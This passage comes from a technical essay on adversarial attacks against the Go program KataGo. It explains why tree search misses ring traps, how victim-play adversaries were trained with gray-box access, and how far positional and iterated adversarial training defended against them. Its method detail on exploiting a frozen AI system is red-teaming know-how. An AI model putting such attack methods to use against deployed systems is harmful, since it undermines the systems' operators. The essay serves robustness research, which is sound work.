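They then compared UCT's estimates for the move into a trap with its estimates for good moves, giving it about as many positions to examine as minimax needed. On the scale here, −1 is a certain loss, and the correct estimate for the trap is close to −1:

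| Level of the trap | Best move according to UCT | Best move according to minimax | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT could hardly distinguish a forced loss from the best move. Each row comes from a single position, so the exact numbers mean little, but a further experiment supports this result. The researchers started UCT from inside the trap, so every visit passed through it, and allowed up to ten times the effort minimax needed. UCT's estimate soon fell to −1 for the level-3 trap. It stayed above −0.15 for levels 5 and 7, though in some runs UCT found the level-7 trap after about five times minimax's effort.

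UCT searched too deep along promising lines when a quick loss was nearby. With a level-5 trap on the board, nearly 70% of its visits went to positions deeper than the opponent's forced win, and with a level-7 trap, nearly 95% did. These experiments used no neural network, so the tree's selection and averaging can miss a short forced win even without a network's blind spot.

Ramanujan and colleagues thought such traps very unlikely in Go, where territory over the whole board decides the result and games rarely end abruptly. The ring attack doesn't strictly contradict them, because play can continue for a hundred moves after the capture. But the capture turns a sure win into a sure loss, which in practice is an abrupt ending, and the adversary achieved this in nearly every game.

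*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) noted that attempts to extend UCT's success to chess had failed. AlphaZero, which also uses MCTS, later played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion alpha-beta program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined 80,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Chess still had traps, but AlphaZero's network had evidently learned enough about dangerous positions to guide its search around most of them. The same dependence on the network hurts a Go program when its network has not learned to recognize a danger.

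### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Searching deeper can make a program's decisions worse, an effect called game-tree pathology. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that this happens to minimax in a large class of artificial games when the evaluation errors are independent and all follow the same distribution. As the search goes deeper, the available moves become increasingly likely to receive the same score, and when they do, the program has to choose at random. If half the moves are good, its chance of picking a good one falls towards 50%.

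This was puzzling because chess programs were improving with deeper search. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) compared two artificial games played on a grid of squares marked +1 or −1. The players take turns cutting the grid into strips and keeping one, until one square remains and its mark decides the winner. In the P-game, invented by Judea Pearl, every mark is random. In the N-game, each mark depends on the sum of random numbers along the path of moves leading to it. Positions that share most of their path therefore have similar strength, as they usually do in chess.

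Both games used the same evaluation, the share of squares that favour a player. Nau simulated 3,200 games of each type with seven moves left and five choices per move, and measured how often minimax preferred a winning move to a losing one:

| Moves searched ahead | P-game | N-game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Looking further ahead made decisions worse in the P-game and better in the N-game. When the search got within one move of the end, its decisions were always right in both games.

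*Pathology in Heuristic Search* (Luštrek, 2008) notes that similarity between neighbouring positions has remained the usual explanation for why real games escape pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan report that *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found pathology to be strongest when neighbouring positions are unlike each other, players have many moves to choose from, and the evaluation distinguishes only a few grades of position. The 2010 paper also found pathology in some parts of chess and in variants of the African game Kalah, so real games are not completely immune.

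Early endings protect against pathology too. Nau reports Pearl's result that, in one class of games, avoiding pathology requires the evaluation error to more than halve with each extra level of search. If some lines of play end early at random points throughout the tree, the pathology disappears. According to *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, the tree stops being pathological once the chance that a given position ends the game passes a threshold. An early ending gives minimax a true result to work with. But early endings are a danger to UCT, as the chess traps showed, because UCT may spend its visits elsewhere and never find them.

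Nguyen and Ramanujan tested MCTS on artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. When the player to move is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ. At γ = 1, a winning player has exactly one winning move at every turn. They ran UCT on 500 games for each setting, with 10 to 100,000 iterations and a maximum depth of 50 moves. At γ = 1, more search led to worse decisions whatever the other settings. At γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves to choose from and the search explored widely. At γ = 0.5, it almost never happened.

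They also proved that at γ = 1 a search that explores widely enough becomes pathological even with a perfect evaluation of every position. The proportion of winning positions deep below a good move becomes almost equal to the proportion deep below a bad one, because both players have had many chances to blunder. Averages over these subtrees therefore barely distinguish the two moves, so averaging can lose a correct answer as well as fail to remove a wrong one.

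Ordinary pathology is a poor explanation for KataGo's losses, even though a threatened ring, which few moves save and most lose, may resemble a game with high γ. KataGo's priors concentrate its search far more than UCT's bonus does, and Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether their effect occurs in real games. Wang and colleagues also found that the adversary wins less often as KataGo searches more, although extra search helps much too slowly.

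Neighbouring positions in Go usually have similar true strength, which protects against pathology, where deeper search leads to worse decisions. When those positions also contain the same ring of stones, the network's errors about them are similar too, so averaging its evaluations does not cancel the errors. The two theories are compatible because one concerns the positions' true strength and the other concerns the network's errors.

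### Mistakes that search does correct

Search works well against errors that change from one position to the next. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Lan and colleagues, who added two carefully chosen moves to a board and made KataGo play badly when it had fewer than 50 visits. With 800 visits, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances was much the same with and without the added moves. The setup was artificial because the network received a history of moves that KataGo would not have chosen. Still, the result suggests that the disturbance was local and that a few hundred evaluations of nearby positions were enough to outweigh it.

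Search also corrects mistakes that a few likely moves expose. In a forced exchange, where each side has one obvious reply, each move might have a prior of 0.9. Of a million visits, about 430,000 would then follow the exchange to its eighth move. KataGo can misjudge the position at the start of such an exchange and still play it correctly, because its search evaluates the board after the captures. This is much harder when the moves leading to the capture have low priors, because the value head's estimates don't direct more visits to them.

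The adversary's play is evidence that tree search can handle rings when it has better estimates. The adversary uses MCTS too, with only 600 visits per move, but its value head was trained on games against KataGo, including those in which KataGo's rings died. It also predicts KataGo's actual replies instead of assuming the best ones. Its forecasts change more slowly than KataGo's and are less confident. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not raise its win rate and may have lowered it, so its advantage does not come from searching deeper.

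## How much error additional search removes

The adversary gained its advantage by training against a KataGo that searched more as the adversary improved, so it learned which traps still work against a long search.

### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues call their method victim-play. Unlike in self-play, the adversary faces a victim whose network never changes, and it learns only from its own turns, because the aim is to exploit the victim, not imitate it. They assume gray-box access, meaning they can run any position through the victim's network but cannot see its weights.

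The adversary uses this access inside its own search. On the adversary's turns, the search picks a move by the usual formula, using the adversary's own network. On the victim's turns, it samples a move from the victim's policy head. This correctly models a victim that plays without search, but underestimates one that searches. A more exact variant runs a full victim search at each of the victim's turns, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits.

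The adversary's network is small, and one evaluation takes about a forty-eighth of the computation that KataGo's 40-block network needs. It started from random parameters, so at first it lost practically every game and had almost no wins to learn from. KataGo's additional outputs, such as the forecast of who will own each point, let it learn from lost games too. The researchers also used a curriculum that began with an early, weak KataGo network as the opponent and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network of 2022 playing without search, they raised the victim's search in steps from 2 visits per move to 131,072, requiring a win rate of 75% before most increases.

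Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, measured in days on one Nvidia V100 chip. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's network took at least 15,881 GPU-days to train, so the attack used about 14% as much compute. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* later raised the estimate for KataGo to 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the share to 10%. The adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo, but its share of compute was higher because the victim's long searches made the last part of the curriculum very compute-intensive. A version of the adversary saved after using 7.6% of KataGo's training compute, on the original estimate, already won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

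### From four thousand visits to ten million

The finished adversary, always with 600 visits per move, played the 2022 network at very different levels of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

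The intervals are calculated from the number of games with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is standard for win rates. The drop from 97.3% to 72% is far too large to be chance, but 50 games are too few to show that ten million visits are better than one million. The largest searches also ran on many parallel processor threads, 1,024 of them at ten million visits, to finish in a reasonable time. Parallel threads weaken a search of a given size, so a single-threaded search might have done better, but it would have been much too slow. Even with parallel threads, ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo beat professionals with less than a hundredth as many visits.

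The researchers' project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows eight of the games at ten million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points. The margins are large because the adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap, so the result depends on whether it captures the ring.

Search also reduced the losses of another program of this type to a similar adversary. According to Wang and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues (2022) trained the adversary against a private copy of AlphaZero. The adversary won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits, a setting at which the copy may or may not have been superhuman.

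A falling win rate does not prove that KataGo judges rings better when it searches more. Wang and colleagues name three other possible causes:

- The adversary predicts its opponent's moves as if KataGo did not search, and this prediction gets worse as KataGo searches more.
- A victim with much more search plays differently from the victims that the adversary met in training.
- A victim that searches more may simply form fewer rings. Their comparison is a person who hates mushrooms, who is less likely to eat a poisonous one but no better at recognising it.

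Poor prediction of the victim's moves probably accounts for much of the drop. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against a victim using a million visits. In five of those losses, it had trapped a ring and would have won with best play, but it blundered and let the ring escape. When the researchers replayed those five positions with the more exact variant, which simulates the victim's search, it found the right move in all of them. Two took only 10 simulated visits, and the hardest took 100,000. If the adversary had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

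KataGo avoiding rings is a weaker explanation, at least at modest levels of search. The team's Go expert studied ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo searching with 1,600 visits, and each contained a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four games the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six KataGo broke out, but mostly with moves that would also make sense as routine tidying by a player who is far ahead. These escapes are therefore weak evidence that KataGo detected the danger.

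### Searching lost positions again

A cleaner test keeps the position fixed and changes only the amount of search. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, had lost to an older version of the adversary. That version had trained against at most 256 visits. In each game, the Go expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then searched that position again with up to 500,000 visits and noted which move ranked first. Some of these moves were inconclusive, typically threats that the opponent must answer but that only postpone the decision.

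They repeated the test on six other positions in which only three moves separated the last chance from the capture:

| Visits | Ten positions: correct | Ten positions: inconclusive | Ten positions: losing | Six three-move positions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
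| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Neither the adversary's predictions nor KataGo's bias toward rings can affect these results, so search does improve the choice of move, but it takes many visits. KataGo outplays the best humans with about 128 visits, yet at 100,000 its first choice was still not a correct move in half of the ten positions. The improvement isn't always steady either. In one position the search ranked a correct move first at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a correct one again at 250,000. In the last of the six three-move positions to be solved, the search still didn't rank a correct move first at a million visits, but did at 2.5 million.

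The expert chose the ten positions by hand, favoring those with clearly right and clearly wrong moves, because many lost positions offer a string of inconclusive moves. Eight out of ten therefore doesn't estimate how many lost games 500,000 visits would have saved. The zeros in the first row also mean little, because KataGo had already lost these games with that much search.

KataGo did much worse in positions from the finished adversary's games. The researchers took five random games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits there. It still chose a losing move in all five. Earlier defences would normally have been even harder to find by search, because the capture was further away.

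With only five positions, a true success rate of about 50% could still, just barely, produce five failures. But in the earlier test, where the adversary had trained against little search, about 300 times the original search corrected eight positions out of ten, while here, where it had trained against a lot, a thousand times the original search corrected none. If both sets were equally hard, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Any difference in difficulty may have a cause other than the adversary's training, because a game that KataGo loses with a million visits is likely to contain a well-hidden trap however the adversary was trained.

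### Traps that move further away

The two tests seem to differ partly in how early KataGo has to act. Wang and colleagues define moves-to-capture as the number of moves from the victim's last chance to win until the capture of the ring. They assume the fastest capture but include any delaying moves the victim actually played, because those may have distracted its search.

They measured this in 25 randomly chosen wins by the older adversary against 1,600 visits and 25 by the finished adversary against ten million. The mean gap was 6.36 moves (standard deviation 2.87) at 1,600 visits and 8.36 moves (standard deviation 2.69) at ten million. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.0143). Six of the low-search games had a gap of three moves, while no high-search game had a gap below five. In the toy tree described earlier, where each move has a prior of 0.1,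 two extra moves multiply the necessary search by a hundred.

The comparison changes both the adversary and the victim's search, so it can't show how much each contributed. A victim that searches more will also escape the shallower traps, and those games drop out of a sample of the adversary's wins, which creates a selection effect. Wang and colleagues are a little too confident when they infer that this effect cannot be large from the adversary's win rate of about three quarters at ten million visits. If the moves-to-capture followed a bell curve with the first group's spread, and KataGo escaped exactly the shallowest quarter of the traps, the mean of the remaining games would rise by about 1.2 moves, more than half of the observed difference. Selection is unlikely to be that perfect, and even then it would leave part of the difference unexplained.

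The adversary's development also suggests that it learned to set deeper traps. The expert looked at sample games from the whole training run of 545 million steps. At around 220 million steps, the adversary consistently beat the 2022 network without search. It surrounded large groups, often not rings, that KataGo could usually save until the move before their capture. This attack almost never won when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. The adversary began to rely mainly on rings at about 270 million steps, but it struggled against search until nearly 500 million. The attacks that succeeded against 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves between the last defence and the capture, and the adversary produced such positions regularly only late in training.

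KataGo's forecast of the winner gives no useful warning of these traps, because it often collapses several moves after the last defence has gone. Wang and colleagues scored KataGo's forecasts at 4,096 visits with a logarithmic penalty, which is 4.6 for a wrong forecast made with 99% confidence and 0.69 for a coin-toss forecast. In games that KataGo lost, the penalty stayed well above its normal self-play level until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. A rule that gave KataGo extra search whenever its forecast became uncertain would therefore often act too late.

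### Attacks that fade with search

Much less search is enough to stop other attacks on KataGo. The adversary that tricks KataGo into passing relies on the scoring rules. It secures one corner and leaves scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controls. Human players would agree that these stones are dead and remove them, but under the computer rules they stay on the board and prevent the area around them from counting as KataGo's territory. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the adversary ahead.

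The network is as wrong here as it is about rings. KataGo won 1.2% of 250 games without search, but after its final move in every game, its value head gave it a winning chance above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was one move from losing by 86. But a very small search corrects this mistake: at eight visits, the adversary's win rate dropped to 15%. The more exact variant still won 88% at eight visits but only 8% at sixteen, and neither worked at 32.

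Simple scripted attacks become ineffective with even less search. One that plays random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo played Black without search, but no scripted attack worked well once KataGo had four visits.

The passing adversary had trained only against victims without search, so comparing it with the ring attack is partly unfair. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes a better comparison, the gift attack, whose adversary trained against a victim using up to 512 visits. The victim was KataGo's December 2023 network, which had already trained on some ring positions. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, and training it took 6% as much compute as training the victim.

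This attack exploits the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture, so an adversary group that looked dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the sacrifice would have gained KataGo nothing.

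The gift attack's success drops sharply once KataGo has more than 1,024 visits. The mistake unfolds within two or three moves, and the attacker cannot make it take longer. For the attack to work, KataGo must search the area enough to find the gift attractive but not enough to see what follows, which is harder to arrange when it searches more. Kellin Pelrine carried out the attack by hand against KataGo without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

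A ring attack works better the less KataGo searches around the ring. KataGo's last chance to defend can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so the attacker can counter a deeper search by setting a trap in which that chance comes earlier.

The gift adversary's wins do not depend entirely on its searching more than the victim (600 visits against 512). Search makes the attack more reliable, as it does for two ring adversaries that also win less often at high visit counts. But when the researchers removed search from all three, they still won between 13% and 29% of games against a victim using 512 visits.

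### Does search protect KataGo?

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* defines a Go program's inference-compute robustness against an opponent as the rate at which its win rate rises as it uses more compute per move. The overall score is the slowest rate among a chosen set of opponents. For comparison, the researchers let the program play a copy of itself that uses a fixed amount of search. If extra search helps much less against an adversary than against the copy, the program lacks this kind of robustness.

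The results for the 2022 network allow a rough calculation of this rate. The attacker's win rate was 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which is a lead of about 623 Elo points, and 72% when it used ten million, a lead of about 164. KataGo therefore gained about 460 points from a little over eleven doublings of its search, or about 41 points per doubling. For ordinary play, Wang and colleagues extrapolate that an earlier KataGo network gains about 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or about 148 per doubling. Each doubling thus helped less than a third as much against the ring attack as in ordinary play.

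This comparison is crude because it uses two networks and two ranges of search, and search may also help less at very high visits in ordinary play. The small number of games matters less, because even if the adversary's true win rate at ten million visits were 58%, the bottom of the confidence interval, KataGo would have gained only about 51 points per doubling. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* found the same pattern in later programs built to resist the attack. They needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat themselves, though extra search worked fairly well against the gift attack.

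Wang and colleagues conclude that search substantially improves robustness and is a useful tool for it, but also that it "is not a practical defense against the attack". The position tests support the first conclusion for an attack that stays the same, since more search corrected most of the mistakes that the older adversary had provoked. The wins at ten million visits and the failures at a billion support the second conclusion for an attacker who can train against a searching victim. That attacker doesn't have to train against as much search as the defender uses. The adversary trained against at most 131,072 visits and still won most of its games against 76 times as many.

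The adversary also uses far less compute per move. About half of its 600 visits call KataGo's network, and the rest call its own network, which needs much less compute. A victim with ten million visits uses tens of thousands of times as much compute on each move and still loses most games. However, the adversary must first be trained, and this takes more compute when the victim searches more, so additional search does provide limited protection.

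Wang and colleagues conclude that, without revolutionary progress in hardware, more search alone is unlikely to remove the weakness. They agree that with infinite search a program could evaluate every move perfectly and would never blunder. But this would also be true of a program with a random network, because the rules alone would then determine each move's value. It therefore doesn't show that KataGo's network makes a search of any practical size reliable. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, and the largest search in these tests made 10⁹ visits.

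## Why training on search results keeps the error, and what outside data changed

More search during play does not make KataGo safe against rings, so any fix has to come from training. Training can correct the error in two ways. The policy head learns to copy the better moves that search finds, and the value head learns from the results of finished games. KataGo still had the error after training on tens of millions of self-play games.

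### One ring through one round of training

Suppose Black's ring needs a defence in a self-play game, where the same network plays both colours. As in the earlier example, the policy head gives the defending move a probability of 0.01, and the value head puts Black's winning chance at 0.98 whatever Black plays. In the later part of KataGo's training, a full search took 1,500 visits, according to a message from David Wu that Wang and colleagues quote.

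When all moves have the same value, the search divides its visits in proportion to the policy head's probabilities, so the defence gets about 15 of the 1,500. The policy head's training target for the defence is therefore still 0.01. The random noise that KataGo adds at the start of a search may send more visits to the defence, but each also returns 0.98, so the search still doesn't favour it.

Black probably plays elsewhere. White could now punish the mistake, but White searches with the same network. Its policy head gives low probabilities to moves that fill the liberties of a safe-looking group, and its value head predicts no gain from them, so White probably plays elsewhere too. If nobody attacks the ring before the game ends, Black wins, and the result agrees with the forecast of 0.98.

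The part about White is an inference, since there seems to be no published count of how often KataGo passes up capturing a ring in self-play. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* comes closest, suggesting that playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration and leave the program stuck in "local equilibria".

One experiment in that paper fits the inference. The researchers trained an adversary to beat KataGo, starting from KataGo's own weights instead of random weights or those of an earlier adversary. The adversary's win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which time other adversaries had clearly improved. A copy of KataGo apparently had trouble finding KataGo's errors. The researchers cite this run only as a sign that the starting point matters, and the adversary might have improved with more training.

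As Wang and colleagues' adversary learned to trap the large groups of later, stronger KataGo networks, it began to lose more often to an early one. The team's Go expert suspected that the early network judged the groups no better but made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do. Some of those moves happened to save the group. Self-play may have trained the habit away, because a defensive move looks wasted against an opponent who never attacks.

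### What a game result measures

The rules of Go decide each result that the value head learns from, but the result depends on how both players played. Suppose that the training data contain many similar positions and that Black won a share w of those games. If the value head forecasts v for all of them, its average logarithmic penalty is

L(v) = −w log v − (1 − w) log(1 − v)

The slope of this curve is −w/v + (1 − w)/(1 − v), which is zero at v = w. The value head therefore does best by predicting how often Black wins when the program plays itself. (AlphaZero's squared penalty leads to the same result.) Self-play results indicate who would win with best play only to the extent that the program plays well.

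Suppose that nothing can save Black's ring if White attacks it, and that Black wins whenever White doesn't. If White captures the ring in a fraction c of the games, training moves the forecast of Black's chance of winning towards 1 − c. The forecast moves towards 0.98 if White captures the ring in 2% of games, and towards 0.10 if White captures it in 90%. Each forecast is accurate for the games used in training, but the correct value with best play is 0.

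White's search also uses the value head, so the capture rate depends on the forecast. Write it as c(v). The forecast stops changing when

v = 1 − c(v)

In an invented example, White captures 2% of rings when the value head puts Black's chance of winning at 0.98, and 95% when it puts that chance at 0.05. Both forecasts match the results that follow, so a program could stay at 0.98 however many games it plays. Real results correct the value head only if a player captures the rings more often.

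### An error at a fixed point

Let fₙ be the network after n rounds of training. Search(fₙ) stands for the self-play games it produces, including the search's preferences among moves and the final results, and Distil stands for training a network on those games. Then

fₙ₊₁ = Distil(Search(fₙ))

The training loop reaches a fixed point when another round leaves the network f unchanged, so that f = Distil(Search(f)). A network that plays perfectly would be a fixed point, because the search could not improve its moves and the game results would match its forecasts. But a network with a blind spot can also be a fixed point. In the ring example, the search returned the same probabilities as the policy head and the game ended as the value head had forecast, so Distil had nothing to correct.

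An error can also persist when search does correct it. In the toy tree described earlier, each move towards the capture has a prior of 0.1, so a search of 1,500 visits reaches a capture two moves away about 15 times, but one four moves away only 0.15 times on average. If a game happens to come within two moves of the capture, White will probably find it, and the network will learn something true about rings from that game.

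In ordinary positions, the loop builds on such discoveries. Once the network has learned that positions two moves before a capture are lost, a search that starts four moves before the capture needs to look only two moves ahead to find the danger. The next round of training can teach this to the network, so the program detects danger a couple of moves earlier with each round. With rings, this progress stops if Distil doesn't turn the few captures into a rule that holds for other rings. The search then has to rediscover the danger each time, and can do so only when the capture is close.

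KataGo never reached a fixed point in the strict sense, because its predictions kept changing from one network to the next. But the blind spot lasted through most of its training. Wang and colleagues tested their finished adversary against a network from about a quarter of the way through that training, and the attack worked well when the network played without search. The adversary also beat the strongest network of 2022, which came about three quarters of the training run later.

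### Too few rings to learn from

Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt "probably" occur in less than 0.1% of games. By that estimate, at most about 57,000 of KataGo's 57 million games would have contained one, but KataGo trains only on a sliding window of recent data. For the 2022 network, the window held about 68 million of 2.9 billion positions, or roughly 1.3 million games. At most about 1,300 of those games would have contained such a ring, and the rings would have differed in size, location and surroundings.

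A rough calculation shows how little the network gains by getting them right. Suppose that one game in a thousand has a threatened ring for a quarter of its length and that White captures it in a tenth of those games. A network that gives Black a 99% chance in these positions pays a logarithmic penalty of about 4.6 when Black loses. Averaged over all training positions, the mistake costs

0.001 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ 0.0001

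A 50% forecast has a loss of 0.69 per position, so even a slight improvement in ordinary forecasts lowers the total loss more than removing this error would. This fits Wu's view that training puts little pressure on the network to replace a simple way of counting liberties that works in more than 99.9% of cases.

Rarity and the shared opponent make each other worse. A program that doesn't recognise a ring's weakness has no reason to steer towards one when attacking, so rings stay rare, and it often fails to punish the few that arise by accident. The two explanations still predict different fixes. Putting more rings on the board while the program continues to play itself should be enough if rarity is the main problem, but if the main problem is the shared opponent, the program needs to play against somebody else.

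### Starting self-play from rings

KataGo's developer, Wu, tried the simpler remedy of starting some self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. These made up 0.08% of self-play games from mid-December 2022. Wu took the positions from the adversary's games. In a message that Wang and colleagues reproduce, he wrote that he spent several hours adding contrasting versions by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. He later added other ring shapes that Go players had found online, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* calls this method positional adversarial training.

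KataGo still played both sides of these games with its usual search, and only the starting positions came from outside the training loop. Within two months, Wu reported that the network's move probabilities and forecasts had shifted dramatically for many ring positions. Both were still improving with each new network, although some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others.

By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new network that used 32 visits per move, and it won only about 6% of 2,050 games when the network used almost no search. So self-play can teach the program about rings when the game starts close enough to the capture. The two players' shared blind spot did not prevent this, which suggests that the larger obstacle is how rarely such positions arise.

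Wu similarly concluded that rings must have been much rarer than a few tenths of a percent before he added them. This is not certain, because the 0.08% he initially added was no higher than his upper limit for naturally occurring rings. The added positions were probably also more instructive than natural ones, because they showed rings in real danger alongside near-copies in which the crucial feature was different.

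What KataGo had learned did not protect it against a new version of the attack. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the corrected networks, and it recovered much of its strength, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* repeated the exercise with two later networks:

| KataGo network | Further training of the adversary (GPU-days) | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
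|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Training for the May 2023 adversary started from the original adversary, and training for each of the two later ones started from the May 2023 adversary. The 17.5% figure comes from only 40 games, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

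Each row involves a different adversary, and some adversaries are better than others, so the rising win rates do not show that KataGo was getting worse. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against the December 2023 network itself. The researchers suspect that the latter's training happened, by bad luck, to settle on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

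Between those two networks, in February 2024, Wu added positions from the latest ring attack and from the gift attack. The old attacks' win rates again fell sharply, from 65% to 3% for the ring adversary at 4,096 visits, and from 91% to 0% over 200 games for the gift adversary at 512 visits. The ring adversary's win rate fell faster than the original one's had after December 2022. A new adversary, which surrounded larger, more oblong rings, still beat the May 2024 network with less than a third of the further training that its predecessors had used.

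Positional training seems to make attacks harder to find without removing the underlying error. Wang and colleagues noted that their retrained adversary needed more compute for each percentage point of win rate than against the unprotected network, and they thought that much more such training might eventually make KataGo take too much compute to exploit. The December 2023 adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, which also suggests that fewer versions of the attack still worked.

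The May 2024 network is the newest in these tests. KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design that same month, but the researchers left them out because the attack software would have needed considerable changes. The tests therefore do not measure how well those larger networks, or the networks of 2025 and 2026, judge rings.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Positional training requires a person to collect the positions, and KataGo still plays against itself. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* also tests a remedy that changes the opponent, called iterated adversarial training. The researchers trained KataGo's 2022 network to beat the original adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved network, and so on for nine rounds.

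In each defensive round, the network played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers chose this mixture after trials in which too large a share of adversary games often made the network much weaker at ordinary Go, and too small a share made it learn the defence slowly. In training, the network used 300 search visits per move and the adversary used 600, which took about the same compute.

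With this defence, the network soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against each adversary it was training to beat, but it rarely reached 100%, even though those adversaries played terrible Go. It did much worse with very little search. In the last round, it won about 97% of its training games at 300 visits but only 74% at eight visits. The search was finding defences that the network had not fully learned, which is the second way an error can persist through training.

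The ninth and last adversary beat the final network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and in 42% at 65,536. It had never trained against more than 512 visits. All nine adversaries captured rings, but they differed in how they built them:

- The adversary from the first round kept a small living group inside the ring.
- The second built a very large inner group.
- From the fourth round to the sixth, the adversary first claimed territory of its own and let the network invade it, which cut off a small group and closed the ring around it.
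- The seventh and eighth used inner groups with one or more kos.
- The ninth ended up with a small diamond of stones, which the network surrounded with a square.

A person defends against all of these in the same way, by capturing the inner group before the opponent captures the ring. This is easy because the inner group has few liberties and cannot escape. The outside data changed what Distil had to fit, but the network seems to have learned each version separately without learning the rule they have in common.

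A commenter in the LessWrong discussion with Wu had suggested that if the network could not learn to recognise rings in general, it might learn to treat them as dangerous in one corner of the board, then forget this when the adversary moved to another corner. This cycle might continue around the board forever. In the experiment, the network did learn special cases, but it did not forget them. Each new network lost to new adversaries but still beat all the earlier ones, probably because its training data included the games from every previous round.

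The researchers trained two new adversaries against the final network, without access to the networks from the intermediate rounds, to check whether the defence had adapted to only one line of adversaries. One started from an early adversary that did not yet rely on rings. It learned to lead the network into a long, winding ring, and won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% of the compute used to train the network. The other started from the original ring adversary and won 91% at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, however, they won only 4% and 5% of games, and further training brought no clear progress.

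The final network is therefore better protected than the 2022 one, which lost almost every game at 4,096 visits. The protection also made it weaker in ordinary play. When the two networks played each other at 4,096 visits, the unprotected 2022 network won 66% of the games, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

The nine rounds of attack took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days for the nine defensive rounds. It is encouraging that defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute, but the number of different attacks in the training data depends on how fast somebody can find them. The researchers think that a large enough collection might protect a Go program completely, and they suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less compute.

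### An evaluator trained on the victim's losses

If KataGo's errors come from its training data, a similar network trained on different data should not share them. Wang and colleagues compared two such networks, KataGo's and that of their first adversary, which tricks KataGo into passing while it is behind. Both networks predict the final score, and the researchers checked their predictions just before the adversary's last move against the actual score.

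The adversary's mean squared error was 3.18, and KataGo's was 49,742. Their square roots give typical errors of about 1.8 and 223 points, on a board with 361 intersections. The adversary's predicted chance of winning was 98.6% on average, and it won 98.8% of the games.

The adversary's network is much smaller than KataGo's and was trained by a similar method. Its advantage was having trained on thousands of these games and their results. Wang and colleagues conclude that neural networks are not inherently unable to judge such positions, and suspect that KataGo fails because the positions are so unlike those in its self-play games.

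This result concerns the passing trick, and the paper gives no similar figures for rings. The test also favored the adversary, which had learned what happens when this particular victim plays on, whereas KataGo's value head had learned what happens when KataGo plays itself. The adversary could therefore forecast the victim's mistakes well without understanding Go well. After studying games that the ring adversary lost, the expert could not rule out that it sometimes misjudges rings itself.

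### An evaluator that calculates the answer

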